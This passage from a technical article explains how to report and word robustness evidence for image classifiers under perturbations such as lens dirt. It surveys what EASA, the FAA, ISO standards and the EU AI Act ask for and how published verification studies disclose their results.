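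One classifier is provably more robust than another on the same images if its certified line lies above the other's searched line. If one has a robust accuracy between 61 and 76 per cent and the other between 55 and 70, the ranges overlap, so either could be more robust.

### Two or more parameters

For two parameters, a table or coloured map can replace the curve. Each entry in the example below gives the certified share and the share without a known failure, in per cent. The spot may lie anywhere in the frame.

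| Radius up to | Opacity up to 0.1 | Opacity up to 0.3 | Opacity up to 0.5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 pixels | 95–95 | 93–94 | 90–93 |
| 20 pixels | 94–95 | 88–92 | 80–88 |
| 40 pixels | 92–94 | 79–88 | 61–76 |

The table shows a workshop, for example, that small spots do little harm even at opacity 0.5. Every entry has to cover the spot's whole range of positions. If evaluators fixed the spot at the centre of the frame to simplify the table, they would miss errors that occur only when the spot covers a sign's upper left corner.

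The evaluator can show where the classifier is weak by dividing the frame into regions and reporting a result for each. Suppose there are nine regions, and the share of images without a known failure is 95 per cent in eight and 41 per cent in the ninth. The average is 89 per cent, but robust accuracy over the whole frame is at most 41 per cent, because an image counts as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly wherever the spot is placed.

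The share of images that are safe over the whole range can be lower than the share in any single region. If there are 100 regions and a different 1 per cent of the images fails in each, 99 per cent of the images are safe in every region, but no image is safe over the whole range. The report therefore needs the figure for the whole range as well as the map. With four parameters, it can map a few pairs, letting the other two parameters vary over their full ranges in each map, and list the parameter values of the worst counterexamples.

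The December 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3, on statistical methods, takes a similar approach (ISO/IEC, 2025). It requires developers to compare robustness in each part of the intended domain with a threshold for that part, and to justify how they divided the domain. They must also test meaningful combinations of perturbations as well as each one separately, where possible. An obvious combination to test is a dirty lens with low sun, because the dirt scatters sunlight.

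### Wording the claim

Each kind of evidence supports a different sentence.

| Evidence | A sentence it supports | Wording it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic certificate | "For 610 of the 1,000 test images, the network gives the correct label under every spot in the stated range, in exact arithmetic." | "The network is robust to dirt on the lens." |
| Certificate with confidence | "For each certified image, we have 99.9 per cent confidence that the smoothed classifier's majority answer is correct for every film up to opacity 0.5." | "The network is proved safe up to opacity 0.5." |
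| Failure-rate bound | "On this image, we have 95 per cent confidence that at most 0.1 per cent of spots drawn uniformly from the range cause an error." | "No spot in the range causes an error." |
| Search without failure | "On 150 images without a certificate, none of the 12,000 spots tested per image caused an error." | "These images are verified." |

The first sentence mentions exact arithmetic because rounding in the deployed network can invalidate a certificate with a very small margin. An evaluator who has also bounded the rounding errors can name the hardware and precision instead.

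A report should state whether its confidence level applies to each certificate separately or to all of them together. Massena and colleagues describe a smoothing method for labelling the pixels of a street scene. It abstains on doubtful pixels and limits the probability that any certificate in the image is false. Classifier tests more often set the confidence level for each image separately, so the evaluator cannot claim the same confidence that all the certificates are true.

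The sentence that gives the failure rate has to include the distribution from which the parameters were drawn. Uniform draws do not support the statement "At most 0.1 per cent of dirt causes an error", because that is a claim about the dirt found on roads.

Words such as "verified" and "guaranteed" are most misleading when they describe the result of a search. Theau and Ducoffe's "guaranteed robustness zone", for instance, is based on attacks that did not succeed often enough. Even for true certificates, Cullen and colleagues want the wording to specify the kind of attack, the size of perturbation and the distribution of data, so that readers do not assume the protection is general.

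Anyone reporting a counterexample can be less cautious, because one run of the network confirms it, but they should state whether dirt on this camera can form the spot that causes the error.

### What aviation authorities ask for

EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, sets out its expectations for machine learning in a concept paper (Issue 02, March 2024). Under objective LM-12, an applicant should verify that the trained model stays stable under expected fluctuations of its input, such as sensor noise, over the whole operational design domain. Objective LM-13 covers robustness in adverse conditions, and its test cases should include difficult conditions within the domain (such as snow or fog for a camera), inputs from outside the domain, and adversarial inputs. The applicant chooses the metrics and acceptable levels, but the perturbations in the stability tests should represent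 the operational design domain.

EASA therefore requires evidence of robustness without prescribing a certificate. It calls formal methods promising for LM-13 but notes that they appear limited to "local evaluations". ISO/IEC also point out in 24029-2 that a guarantee about one test image does not extend to the others. The 610 certificates in the example can support an application, but they cannot show on their own that the classifier is stable over a whole domain.

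EASA also asks for a numerical limit on how much worse the model may perform on unseen data. It concedes that theoretical limits for large networks are often too loose to be useful, and points to an alternative, which is to calculate limits from a large separate test set. The range from 58 to 79 per cent is a limit of this kind for robust accuracy.

EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, a joint study with the avionics manufacturer Collins Aerospace, concludes that formal methods can help assess stability and robustness for several objectives in Issue 02. It does not recommend a specific method or tool.

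A certificate would not make machine learning acceptable for the most critical functions either. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that EASA will at first accept no machine learning in items at the two highest assurance levels, A and B.

EASA has begun to turn the guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, which sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply these specifications to individual fields of aviation. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation, and took comments until 12 August. In a paper for a conference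 of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) still described both documents as proposals.

The conference paper also recommends that an organisation that relies on an AI-based tool for safety work, without independently checking its output, should have the tool qualified to a level that matches the risk. The same reasoning applies to network verifiers, even though they are mostly ordinary programs, because accepting a certificate usually means trusting the verifier.

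Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the 2024 roadmap of the FAA, the American regulator, as a strategy of extending existing certification methods step by step, starting with less critical functions and with networks that no longer learn in service. The FAA and each applicant agree on new kinds of evidence in a document called an issue paper. The roadmap therefore prescribes no certificate and leaves the form of the robustness evidence to each project.

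Both regulators are helping to develop a common industry standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation electronics, put a draft out for comment in August 2025 (*Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That month, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE has also scheduled a report with supporting information for June 2027, according to its working group page, *WG-114*. An applicant claiming compliance should name the edition or draft the claim is based on.

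### Road vehicles and the AI Act

For cars, ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the design cannot handle a situation. Dirt on a lens can be a triggering condition, the standard's term for a circumstance that sets off such a hazard. The manufacturer has to look for these conditions, test the vehicle's response and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adds guidance on AI components, including their data and the safety argument for them. Both call for evidence that the system can handle foreseeable conditions, but neither requires a mathematical certificate.

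Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use and, where appropriate, take measures against inputs designed to make the model err. The article sets no numerical threshold for robustness and requires no certificate.

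The Act leaves cars and aircraft largely to the EU's existing vehicle and aviation legislation, but new rules under that legislation have to take the Act's requirements, including those in Article 15, into account. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to the part of the Act that contains Article 15.

### What published evaluations disclose

Refaeli and colleagues report their wildfire study in nearly the same format as the worked example. They count proofs, counterexamples and timeouts separately and give the time limit for each query, so a reader can calculate lower and upper bounds on the share of scenes where the detector meets the requirement.

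Durand and colleagues disclose more about the image processing and less about the failures. For sideways turns of up to 5 degrees, they certified 25 of 100 digit images, and no query on the digits timed out. But they do not say how many of the other 75 have a counterexample that survives redrawing the turned image, so robust accuracy could be anywhere from 25 per cent to the accuracy on clean images. For the runway classifier, the main text gives only the certified shares.

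Collins Aerospace's application to the FAA is one of the few that outsiders can compare with these studies, although it does not involve a camera. It covers a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, a function assigned the low assurance level D. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, Collins described the network, its operational design domain, its training data and procedure, and its test results for accuracy and reliability. The FAA then approved an issue paper that sets out how such evidence can show compliance.

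For perception, the missing upper figure often takes little computation to obtain. Durand and colleagues could have drawn each of their 100 digit images at 100 angles between 0 and 5 degrees and run the classifier on all of them. These 10,000 runs of a small network would probably take minutes, and any wrong answer would have confirmed a failure on an uncertified image.
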